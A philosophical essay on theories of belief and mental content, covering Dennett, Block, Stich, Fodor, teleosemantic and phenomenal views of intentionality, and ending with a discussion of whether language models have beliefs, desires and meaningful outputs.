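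This improves on Dennett's test because it doesn't depend on whether the observer is clever enough to do without the intentional stance. McCarthy could reply that the three beliefs he attributes to a thermostat unify all the different mechanisms people have used to build thermostats. But explaining what many devices have in common isn't a reason to think that any one of them has a goal it can pursue in more than one way.

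### The right behaviour from the wrong source

A machine that behaves exactly like a person is a harder case for Dennett. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block begins with all the conversations that anyone could type in an hour, which are finite in number because English has finitely many words. A team of programmers picks out and stores those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

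The judge could ask anything and get a sensible answer, and we could predict the machine's answers quite well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes. Yet Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The copyist's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well the copyist plays chess.

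Nobody could build this machine. If about 10^15 different twenty-word sentences make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a single conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, even if nobody could build it. He was attacking a behaviourist view of intelligence, but the same answer applies to the claim that predictability is all there is to believing.

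*True Believers* contains a partial reply. Dennett points out that as we demand more varied behaviour from a machine, any simple-minded design becomes unmanageably large. Something as compact as a brain can cope with endless new situations only if it represents the world very efficiently. So in practice, anything that passes his test will have a rich inner organisation. That is a good reason to trust the test, but it makes predictability merely a sign of the inner organisation that matters.

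*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block designed the machine to answer as a person would for the whole hour, so any difference in its behaviour would have to appear beyond that hour.

Dennett once conceded that discovering some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians would upset our view of them as believers. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, observes that the puppets would be just as predictable as before, so by Dennett's test they should still have beliefs. Dennett could reply that the beliefs belong to the Martians, since they are listening and deciding what the puppets will say. He can't say the same about Block's programmers, who may have died before the judge started typing.

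### People who reason badly

Stich mainly objects that Dennett's account leaves no room for ordinary mistakes. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. But when a boy at a lemonade stand gives us two cents too little in change, we suppose that he isn't very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat us.

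Stich compares two men at a factory after an accident. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that implied an equation any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto had memorised the rule that a flashing red light means evacuate. He says he saw the light flash and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. We excuse Oscar, but we suspect Otto of hiding something, because we can't imagine making his mistake ourselves.

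Stich infers that we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. This develops Quine's idea that we report a belief by imagining ourselves in the believer's place. Stich also doubts that we know what the ideal is. He asks, for example, whether Descartes should have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog should believe that there is a fly on its right or only that there is food there.

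Evolution cannot supply the standard either, though Dennett had hoped it would help. An animal that gets sick from one food and then avoids every food that looks like it will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, and may live longer because of them.

Dennett answered that we start by assuming perfect rationality, then correct for common human failings as we learn about them. This accounts for the lemonade stand example, since the interpretation that best predicts the boy's behaviour includes his bad arithmetic. It also makes rationality less important than Dennett's four steps suggest. If the aim is to predict behaviour, we should attribute whatever beliefs predict it best, whether or not the person ought to have them.

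### Does a useful attribution have to be true?

A theory can be useful but false, as Ptolemy's was. McCarthy (1990) adds that predictions aren't all we want from a theory. Someone could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and still not know that energy is conserved. Likewise, we want to be able to say that no argument we might try would persuade a certain man that 2 + 2 = 5.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A ship's centre of gravity isn't a part that anyone could remove, but the claim that it lies below the waterline is true or false depending on how the ship's weight is distributed. He contrasts centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he has ever lost, a point that can be defined just as exactly but is useless. Usefulness explains why we talk about centres of gravity and not the sock point, but it isn't what makes statements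 about either of them true.

The same could hold for beliefs. When Ptolemy said that the sun goes round the earth, he made a claim about two particular bodies, and it could be false however well he predicted. If a belief report means only that there is a certain pattern in what a person does and would do, then finding the pattern is enough to make the report true. Stich thinks it also means that the person is in an inner state that helps to cause the behaviour. Bennett suggests separating whether "Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge" is true from whether some item in Sydney is her belief. We can say yes to the first and leave the second open.

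So Dennett's view does give belief reports a truth condition:

"x believes that p" is true if and only if x is an intentional system and the most predictive interpretation of x includes the belief that p.

However, there may be no single most predictive interpretation. A ship has only one centre of gravity, but Jones's and Brown's interpretations of Ella may predict her behaviour equally well, and we also have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. McCarthy had proposed much the same rule that we applied to Ahmed, which counts only what all the reasonably good interpretations share. Under this rule, Ella believes whatever Jones and Brown agree she believes, but where they disagree, neither report is determinately true.

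Bennett agrees with Dennett that such cases have no hidden answer. But he doesn't claim to know how common they are, and he shows how further behaviour can settle some that seem impossible to decide. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it may want the others to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If monkeys respond to news of a leopard in several ways, and the caller calls whenever any of those responses would be appropriate, we have reason to mention the leopard when we describe what the caller wants.

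McCarthy expected ties to be rare. He compared working out someone's beliefs to breaking a code, and codebreakers almost never find two solutions to a message unless it is very short. In 1981 Dennett cited this comparison with approval and called the threat of radically different interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. Ella's case weakens the comparison, though it doesn't contradict Dennett, who says only that such a case could happen. A codebreaker normally has to account for every letter. One who could dismiss thirteen letters in a hundred as misprints, as Jones and Brown in effect do, would need a longer message to be sure of having the only solution.

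Interpreters can choose which patterns in Ella's behaviour to rely on, depending on what they want to do, but they don't decide which patterns exist or how well each one predicts. Someone betting on Ella's dinner may prefer Jones's simpler scheme. Ella's doctor should act on Brown's warning, because an unnecessary visit does little harm and a missed one could be fatal. That gives the doctor a reason to visit, but it isn't evidence that Brown is right about what Ella wants.

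## Can facts inside the mind settle what behaviour leaves open?

Jones and Brown judged Ella by her behaviour. Perhaps some fact about what was going on inside her could have settled which of them had identified her real beliefs. Dennett thought there was no such fact. Jerry Fodor disagreed, because he thought a belief is a particular brain state with a particular content, whether or not any interpreter can work out that content.

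### Sentences in the brain

On Fodor's view, someone who believes that Rover attacked Fluff has a sentence in her brain that means that Rover attacked Fluff, and this sentence affects what she does in the way beliefs typically do. If she wants Rover to attack Fluff, she has the same sentence, but it affects what she does in the way desires typically do. Fodor called the system of these sentences the language of thought. It isn't English, since infants seem to think before they can talk. But like English it has parts that can be recombined, so anyone who can think that Rover attacked Fluff can also think that Fluff attacked Rover.

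Fodor's main evidence was our success in explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. He thought the best explanation of this success is that people have inner states with roughly the contents we attribute to them, and that these states cause their behaviour. Dennett agreed about the success but thought a pattern in behaviour was enough to account for it. Fodor's theory handles Alice's case better. She had two good reasons for going to her office. If her inner sentence about e-mail caused her to get up and the one about her research assistant played no part, she went because of the e-mail, even if nothing in her behaviour reveals it.

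But finding a sentence in Alice's brain wouldn't tell us what it means. A neuroscientist who discovered an inner symbol that becomes active when rabbits run past would be in much the same position as Quine's linguist. "%" means per cent because people have agreed to use it that way. Inner symbols can't get their meaning from agreement, since people need thoughts before they can agree on anything. Philosophers therefore say that "%" has derived intentionality, because it gets its meaning from our thoughts, while our thoughts have original intentionality, because they don't get their meaning from anybody's thoughts. Fodor wanted to explain original intentionality without using words such as "means" or "refers".

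### Why "horse" doesn't mean "horse or cow"

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. This example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* takes from Dennis Stampe, suggests that a symbol in the brain might mean whatever causes it.

Suppose a man sees a cow on a dark night and thinks it is a horse. The cow has caused his "horse" symbol. If the symbol means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and his thought is true. The same would be true of any other mistake, so nobody could ever be wrong about what they saw. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the meaning becomes a list joined by "or".

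The problem also arises when the man makes no mistake. If we ask him what jockeys ride, our question will make him think of horses, but his symbol doesn't mean "horse or question about jockeys".

We could try counting only what causes the symbol in normal conditions, such as good light. That rules out the cow, but it doesn't settle the question about jockeys, which we can ask even in broad daylight. We would also still need to explain why the symbol means horses and not images of horses, since even in the best light a horse causes the symbol by way of an image on the retina. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober use "the hard problem" for the task of excluding both the wrong objects and these intermediate causes.

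Fodor's own solution relies on how the causes depend on one another. Leaving out some refinements, he held that the man's symbol means "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause the symbol.
2. Other things, such as cows on dark nights, cause it only because horses do.
3. Horses would still cause it even if the other things didn't.

Suppose a man in the dark mistakes a cow for a horse, so the cow causes the same mental symbol that horses cause. If we give him a torch, cows stop causing the symbol but horses don't. If horses had never caused it, though, he wouldn't have used it for a cow he mistook for a horse, or when we asked him about jockeys. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, because these other uses depend on the link between horses and the symbol, but that link doesn't depend on them.

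Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, asks why the symbol shouldn't mean something like "horse or other animal that looks like a horse". The symbol would then apply to the cow, and cows wouldn't depend on horses for their power to cause it. To rule this out, Fodor has to show that cows do depend on horses in this way. He can't do so by saying that the man is trying to pick out horses, because that assumes what the symbol means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a recurring problem for causal theories, and no solution to the disjunction problem has won general agreement.

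Fodor's conditions don't help much with Quine's rabbit example either. Whenever a rabbit causes a symbol, so do undetached parts of the rabbit, and neither causal link seems to depend on the other in the way that a cow's causing the symbol for horses depends on horses causing it. To exclude the parts as the symbol's meaning, Fodor had to look at how symbols combine, as in his example of something that is both a rabbit and an ear.

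### What does the frog see?

Other philosophers explain meaning by biological function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a brain state could have the function of occurring when a fly is nearby, and it would be mistaken if it occurred when there wasn't one. This would explain, without mentioning anybody's intentions, how error is possible.

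The standard example is the frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things in its pond are flies, but it will also swallow a lead pellet if we toss one past it. Some state of its visual system sets off the tongue, and there are at least three candidates for what this state means:

| What is in front of the frog | "There's a fly" | "There's food" | "There's something small, dark and moving" |
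| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark, edible beetle on the move | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet in flight | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Only frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at hands. In the other three cases a healthy frog does the same thing, so we can't tell from its behaviour which column is right.

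Fodor argued that evolution can't settle what a frog's mental state represents either. If all and only the flies in a pond are small dark moving things, a frog that snaps at flies does exactly as well as one that snaps at small dark moving things. In *Against Darwinism*, he adds that "selected for" creates a non-extensional context, just as "believes that" does. A mechanism selected for catching flies isn't thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if these are the same things. So the biological vocabulary meant to explain intentionality itself has one of Chisholm's marks of intentionality.

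Defenders of functions reply that "selected for" is about causes. Hearts have always thumped when they pumped, but only the pumping helped animals survive. *Darwin and Disjunction* points out that biologists who study foraging need such distinctions, because an animal's state solves a problem only under some descriptions.

That is a good answer to Fodor, but it doesn't decide between food and small dark moving things, because both helped to cause the frog's success. Its ancestors got fed by detecting things that were small, dark and moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example, in which a gene changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope live on higher ground, where it finds richer grass and stays healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

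Two of the leading theories each assign the frog's visual state a single content, but they disagree about which. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. In the past, snapping fed frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she says the state means that there is food there. Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. It responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and evolution can't have selected it for a sensitivity it never had. She concludes that the state means something like "small, dark and moving".

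Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes Millikan's answer look strange. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu means that there are fewer snorf this way, and she accepts this result. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk eagerly towards a red flag planted in the middle of a pack of snorf.

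Millikan and Neander could agree about everything in the frog's eye, brain and ancestry and still disagree about what its visual state means. There may still be a fact that makes one of them right, since one may have a better theory of representation. They may also want to explain different things, such as how a frog sees and why its snapping usually benefits it. Dennett and the British philosopher David Papineau both accept that the frog's case is indeterminate, which Papineau attributes to the frog's lack of separate beliefs and desires.

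People do have separate beliefs and desires, and Papineau uses them to say what a belief means. Suppose Sydney's desire has the function of getting her beer, and it combines with a belief to send her to the fridge. Her belief is then that there is beer in the fridge, because that has to be true for the trip to satisfy her desire. But the floor also has to bear her weight, and we don't want to include that in her belief. Desires that nobody has had before are another difficulty. Someone might want to dance round a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, and evolution can't have selected anyone for that desire. Papineau can say that people build new desires out of old concepts, but he then has to explain the concepts.

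Fred Dretske once thought that an animal's states have definite meanings only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. This view suits human beings better than frogs, but it requires a point at which learning stops and mistakes become possible. Fodor questioned whether anything marks that point. It is also hard to see how any theory of this kind could cover thoughts about quarks, which are present everywhere and so can't make the difference between success and failure.

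### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett once suggested to Fodor that they approach the problem of error through a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Fodor said the case was irrelevant because machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett made the case his main argument against the distinction between original and derived intentionality.

An American vending machine accepts a quarter by entering a state we can call Q. If a slug puts it into Q, we say the machine has made a mistake, but only because its owners want it to accept quarters. Panama used to mint a coin, the quarter-balboa, from the same stock as US quarters, and standard machines couldn't tell the two apart. If we ship the machine to Panama to sell soft drinks, quarter-balboas become the right coins and US quarters become slugs. Q used to mean "US quarter" and now means "quarter-balboa", though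 nothing inside the machine has changed.

Dennett says that what Q means when the machine accepts its first Panamanian coin depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then it has correctly identified one. If the machine arrived by accident, the first Q means nothing, and later ones mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody has put the machine to use. Nobody supposes there is a deeper fact about what Q means.

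Dennett thinks people are no different from the machine. He imagines a planet with animals called schmorses, which look just like horses but belong to another species. If we took a man there without telling him and showed him a schmorse, we could say either that he falsely believes he is seeing a horse or that he correctly believes he is seeing one of the local animals. Fodor and Searle would insist that there is a fact about what he believes, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks there needn't be, any more than there is for the machine.

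Dennett supports this with another story. You want to live in the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen until 2401 and build a robot to protect your capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and perhaps bargain with other robots, one of which might persuade it to give up its mission. He argues that if this robot has only derived intentionality, because you designed it for your own purposes, then so do we, because natural selection designed us to preserve our genes.

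This comparison goes too far. Q is about quarters because of what people think and want, but natural selection, as Dennett stresses, represents nothing and has no purposes. So even if our thoughts get their contents from natural selection, they don't get them from anybody's thoughts, and that is all that defenders of functional theories mean by original intentionality.

Dennett's point about indeterminacy still holds, however. If a thought's function fixes its meaning, the meaning can be no more definite than the function. Where the evidence supports two functions equally, he says, we can't decide between them by appealing to what natural selection intended, because it has no intentions.

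One of Dennett's examples is a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. We show them some acetylene, and they call it glug. Nothing in their history or dispositions determines whether they are wrong, because "glug" might mean methane or any gas of that chemical family. Dennett concludes that there is "nothing to tell", and I think he is right. But when they say there is glug in the marsh today, their statement is true on either interpretation.

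### Do I know that I mean rabbits?

Searle thought we had been looking in the wrong place. Whatever a scientist could learn about my behaviour or my ancestors, I already know what I mean by "rabbit". In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) he uses this to turn Quine's argument upside down:

1. If meaning consists only of dispositions to speak in response to stimulation, no fact determines whether I mean rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.
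2. I know that I mean rabbits.
3. So meaning doesn't consist only of such dispositions.

He adds that if Quine were right, we couldn't understand him, because we would hear no real difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". Most people will see the appeal of this argument. Scott Soames observes that if Quine's arguments succeed, Soames himself can't accept that his son Brian used to refer affectionately to his pet rabbit, Bigwig.

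Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, replies that a behaviourist can explain how we tell "rabbit" from "rabbit stage", because each requires a translation manual to translate the word for "same" differently. A hunter told to spear a couple of rabbits for the feast doesn't ask whether this means rabbits or stages of rabbits. He takes his own language at face value, and Gregory thinks this habit is all that Searle finds when he introspects.

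Searle had already considered the suggestion that we take our own language at face value. He wrote that if behaviourism is true, "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy", and the face value of our words is counterfeit. Gregory answers that only someone who already believes in determinate meanings would call it counterfeit.

I can tell that thinking about a rabbit is different from thinking about a stage in a rabbit's life, but a rival interpretation can preserve this difference, as it did for Agnes and Rome. To refute Quine, I also have to know which of the two thoughts is about rabbits. I naturally say it is the one I express with "rabbit", but an interpreter can accept that sentence and reinterpret "rabbit".

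Searle would say that I don't need words to know this, and perhaps he is right. But it is hard to describe an experience that would favour the rabbit interpretation over all its rivals without using "rabbit", or a similar word, to say what the experience is of.

One can also believe that contents are determinate without sharing Searle's grounds for his second premise. Millikan thinks that what our thoughts mean depends partly on their history, which we can't discover by introspection. She calls the opposite view "meaning rationalism".

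### Does experience fix what we think?

Terence Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham are closer to Brentano, who thought that we perceive our own mental acts with certainty. They hold that some mental states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them, which they call phenomenal intentionality. They accept that causes and functions leave too many candidates for what a thought means. But conscious thoughts do have definite contents, they argue, so something else must fix them. Pautz quotes them in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* as declaring that "content determinacy is fixed phenomenally".

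Davidson's Swampman story helps their case. In it, a freak collision of particles in a swamp creates an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman walks, talks and makes jokes as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Theories based on function imply that none of his thoughts is about anything. Dretske was willing to accept this. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, and said that if the needle on the copy's "fuel gauge" doesn't move, we can't call it broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. But Swampman is a harder case than the car because he may be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and then at least one of his states has content.

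Laird Addis, in another chapter of Forrai and Kampis's *Intentionality Past and Future*, asks us to imagine that Mars has just exploded. Each of us is certain that we are imagining this about Mars and not Jupiter. Addis thinks the best explanation is that we are directly aware of a property of our own minds that points to Mars by its nature. He also argues that there must be such properties whether or not we notice them. If one person is thinking of mermaids and another of unicorns, they will give different answers when we ask what they are thinking about. Mermaids and unicorns can't cause this difference, since they don't exist, so something in the two people must cause it.

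The British philosopher G. E. Moore was drawn to this second argument in 1910, but admitted that when he examined his own consciousness he could "discover none". The argument does show that the two people differ inside, which Quine could accept, but not that the inner difference has a meaning by its very nature. I can't seriously doubt that I am thinking of Mars rather than Jupiter, but this doesn't rule out every rival interpretation. One that took all our names for planets to refer to stages of planets would distinguish Mars from Jupiter just as well.

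White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, is sympathetic to phenomenal intentionality but calls earlier claims that it solves the problem of indeterminacy "largely programmatic". He tries to explain how experience could make content determinate by appealing to attention and the Gestalt principles, which describe how we see some things as belonging together. When a rabbit runs across a field, for example, its ears, back and legs move together, and we see one animal rather than a collection of parts. This seems a real reason to take the content to be rabbits rather than rabbit parts, at least in perception. A defender of Quine could reply that our experience merely groups the parts that belong to one rabbit, but that is a less natural description of what we see.

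This is harder to extend to thoughts that don't come from perception, and White leaves that task aside. Two people may both think that the author of the *Iliad* was blind, one while picturing an old man with a lyre and the other while hearing the words in her head. They have the same thought, although their experiences seem to have little in common. Some philosophers say there is also a distinctive experience of thinking that very thing, but others can't find it. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, conclude that we have too little reason to think experience fixes even the beliefs we form by perception, and positive reason to doubt that it fixes any others.

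Experience alone can't settle whether the man on the other planet believes he is seeing a horse or a schmorse either, because the two look the same to him. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can reply that his experience fixes how he thinks of the animal, and that his surroundings and history fix the rest of his belief's content. Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, says that when we try to understand someone, the content we want to grasp is how her thoughts represent things *to her*. On that account, there may be a definite fact about how the man conceives of the animal but no fact about which species he has in mind.

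Most beliefs aren't conscious at any given moment. Chalmers notes that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. Brentano's inner perception doesn't cover such beliefs, and Addis says they have no literal intentionality. He treats a sleeper's belief that whales are mammals as a brain state that disposes her to behave in certain ways and to have certain conscious thoughts, much as solubility disposes sugar to dissolve.

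Like Quine's account, this view appeals to dispositions, but they are dispositions to have conscious thoughts rather than to speak. If conscious thoughts have definite contents, these dispositions may be definite too, even if dispositions to speak are not. Sydney can believe that there is beer in the fridge while she is busy with something else, because she would consciously judge that there is if the question came up. But this doesn't help with Geraldine, whose judgements about Adam change with her mood, even if each judgement has a definite content.

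## Which theories of belief allow that a language model has beliefs?

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, and its developers usually train it further to act as an assistant. Given some text, it calculates how probable each possible next word or part of a word is, adds one of the likelier ones to the text and repeats the process. Describing this mechanism doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs, since a complete account of Sydney's neurons wouldn't mention beliefs either. We also need to know what a theory of belief requires.

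### The interpretationist argument

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to an example. Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It will probably answer that Lu is human, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The text the model learned from and the weights it acquired could explain this answer, but nobody can work out the model's answers from them. It is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such people.

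They judge an explanation by its accuracy, how easily we can derive predictions from it, and how wide a range of situations it covers. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the last test, much like the beliefs we invented for Dennett's lectern. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might fool somebody for an hour, but we explain its replies and blunders better by saying that it looks up stock responses.

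Lederman and Mahowald compare language models' mistakes to our slips of the tongue, which don't show that we lack beliefs. If a model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it still helps us predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself whenever we asked about Lu, we should stop attributing beliefs about Lu to it, and if it contradicted itself on every subject, we should stop attributing any beliefs to it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models are consistent enough for attributed beliefs to predict their behaviour well.

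Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman extended the argument to desires in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman hold that a model in a conversation tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. They regard these as real desires because, under interpretationism, a model cannot merely seem to have desires.

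Even an interpretationist has to compare this explanation with its rivals. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) prefers to say that the model predicts what a helpful assistant would say. Congdon's account is just as easy to use and leads us to expect the same answers about Lu. Both accounts also lead us to expect villainous replies if we ask the model to play a villain, since Goldstein and Lederman can say that the prompt has given it that goal. To choose between the accounts, we would have to find a situation in which their predictions differ.

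### What happens inside

Other theories require more than the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, list five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representations. An inner state must carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from some process of selection. They argue that language models have inner states that meet all five.

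One of their main examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

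This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the game, but it doesn't settle what the model's internal states mean. The moves determine the position, so a state that carries information about the board also carries information about the list of moves. We could read the same state as "this square is black" or as "the list so far is of such-and-such a kind", just as we could read the frog's state in several ways. The model's training doesn't settle which reading is right, because it favoured whatever made the model better at predicting the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves leave open exactly which things in the world language models represent.

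Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident that language models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act. They consider the evidence inconclusive, although the way models play games suggests that models can plan to reach a goal.

The case is stronger for what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call language agents. These are programs that give a language model a memory and have it make plans. In one experiment, a group of such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them started out with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round inviting all the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories and reach roughly these verdicts:

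| Theory | What a belief requires | Do language agents have beliefs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of the belief | Yes |
| Dispositionalism without experience | Dispositions to act and reason as a believer would | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | The same, plus dispositions to have certain experiences | Borderline, if they aren't conscious |
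| Representationalism | An inner representation that plays the right causal role | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that works as human beliefs do, according to psychology | Perhaps not |

The verdict on representationalism relies on the agent's memory, which is a file of English sentences. These sentences have meanings and affect what the agent does, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent has a language of thought, namely English. Fodor might have objected that the sentences, like the "%" sign, have only derived intentionality. Dennett wouldn't have counted this against the agent, since he thought that our own thoughts have only derived intentionality too.

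The table leaves out the view that conscious experience gives thoughts their content. On that view, whether a language model has beliefs depends on whether it is conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the required experience.

### Who is Marion Starlight?

Lederman and Mahowald also argue from what models write. Some people compare a language model to a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written without believing any of it. When a photocopier prints the name "Shakespeare", the name refers to Shakespeare because the author of the original page used it to refer to him.

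A new sentence can get its meaning from old ones. Suppose a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another at random. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", that sentence is false but meaningful, though perhaps nobody has written it before. It is meaningful because people gave the words their meanings and the program kept the structure of a sentence that somebody wrote.

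Names that a model invents are harder to explain. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and write about them under an invented name, it described Marion Starlight, who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have got that reference from the training text if nobody there had called him that. The same problem would arise if a model drew a new picture out of keyboard characters and named its parts.

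On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. That suggests that GPT-4 had such an intention, unless a human being supplied it. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* But models that never had this kind of training can probably invent names too.
- *The developers.* One team might build a model to chat with people, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could produce names that refer.
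- *The user.* But a random process might happen to produce the same prompt, and then no user would have intended anything.
- *The reader.* Suppose a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rains. We could learn about the weather from the frog, but it wouldn't be using the English word.

They claim only that this gives us some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the reply that "Marion Starlight" doesn't really refer to anyone. This reply seems reasonable, because we can tell that the description fits Robespierre without supposing the name refers to him. It is especially tempting when the prompt came about by chance.

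### Do the outputs mean anything?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the names refer, so the model probably has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also think that words need intentions behind them, but they argue that the model doesn't have the right ones, so its words mean nothing.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for a small flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Most of us would still judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. So her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners naturally take it another way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same is true of words in general, since any string of letters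 could have meant something else. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say what she does.

They give several reasons to think that language models have no such intentions. Before a model processes text, software cuts the text into pieces and assigns each piece a vector, or list of numbers. The string "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. The model learns only to predict the next piece of text. Because its choice of words is partly random, it can give conflicting answers to the same question.

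The point about vectors is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model then updates each vector many times, using information from the preceding text. Its internal state when it writes "bat" in a story about caves can therefore differ from its state when it writes "bat" in a report on a cricket match. Beckmann and Butlin describe a case that looks even more like an intention. Researchers asked Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line and influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

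Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that planning to write the word "rabbit" is different from meaning rabbits by it. They also argue that vectors, like marks on paper, can be interpreted in endless ways. Quine would have said the same about Sita's nerves. If this is a reason to deny that a model's states have definite meanings, it is also a reason to doubt that Sita's two concepts of a bat are definite, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye take them to be.

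Another reply is that models borrow meanings from us. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that a student who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, even if the sentence is false, because other people have used the name for him. Models learn from words that people have used to refer to things in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's example that if he named his pet aardvark "Napoleon", he wouldn't be referring to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, we have to intend to use it as others do, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model can have that intention.

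*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that such a history links ChatGPT's names to ours, but argues that its outputs can still be true or false. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) suggests that we treat the outputs as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that we can learn truths from the outputs.

Even if they are right about the words, a model might still have beliefs. Most people would accept that a mouse can believe there is a cat nearby without producing meaningful sentences. Their remarks about training suggest a rival account of what the model believes, since they allow that any beliefs it has are about which pieces of text tend to occur together. On that account, the model has beliefs about what usually follows the words "professor of French history", but none about Lu.

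### "Just" predicting the next word

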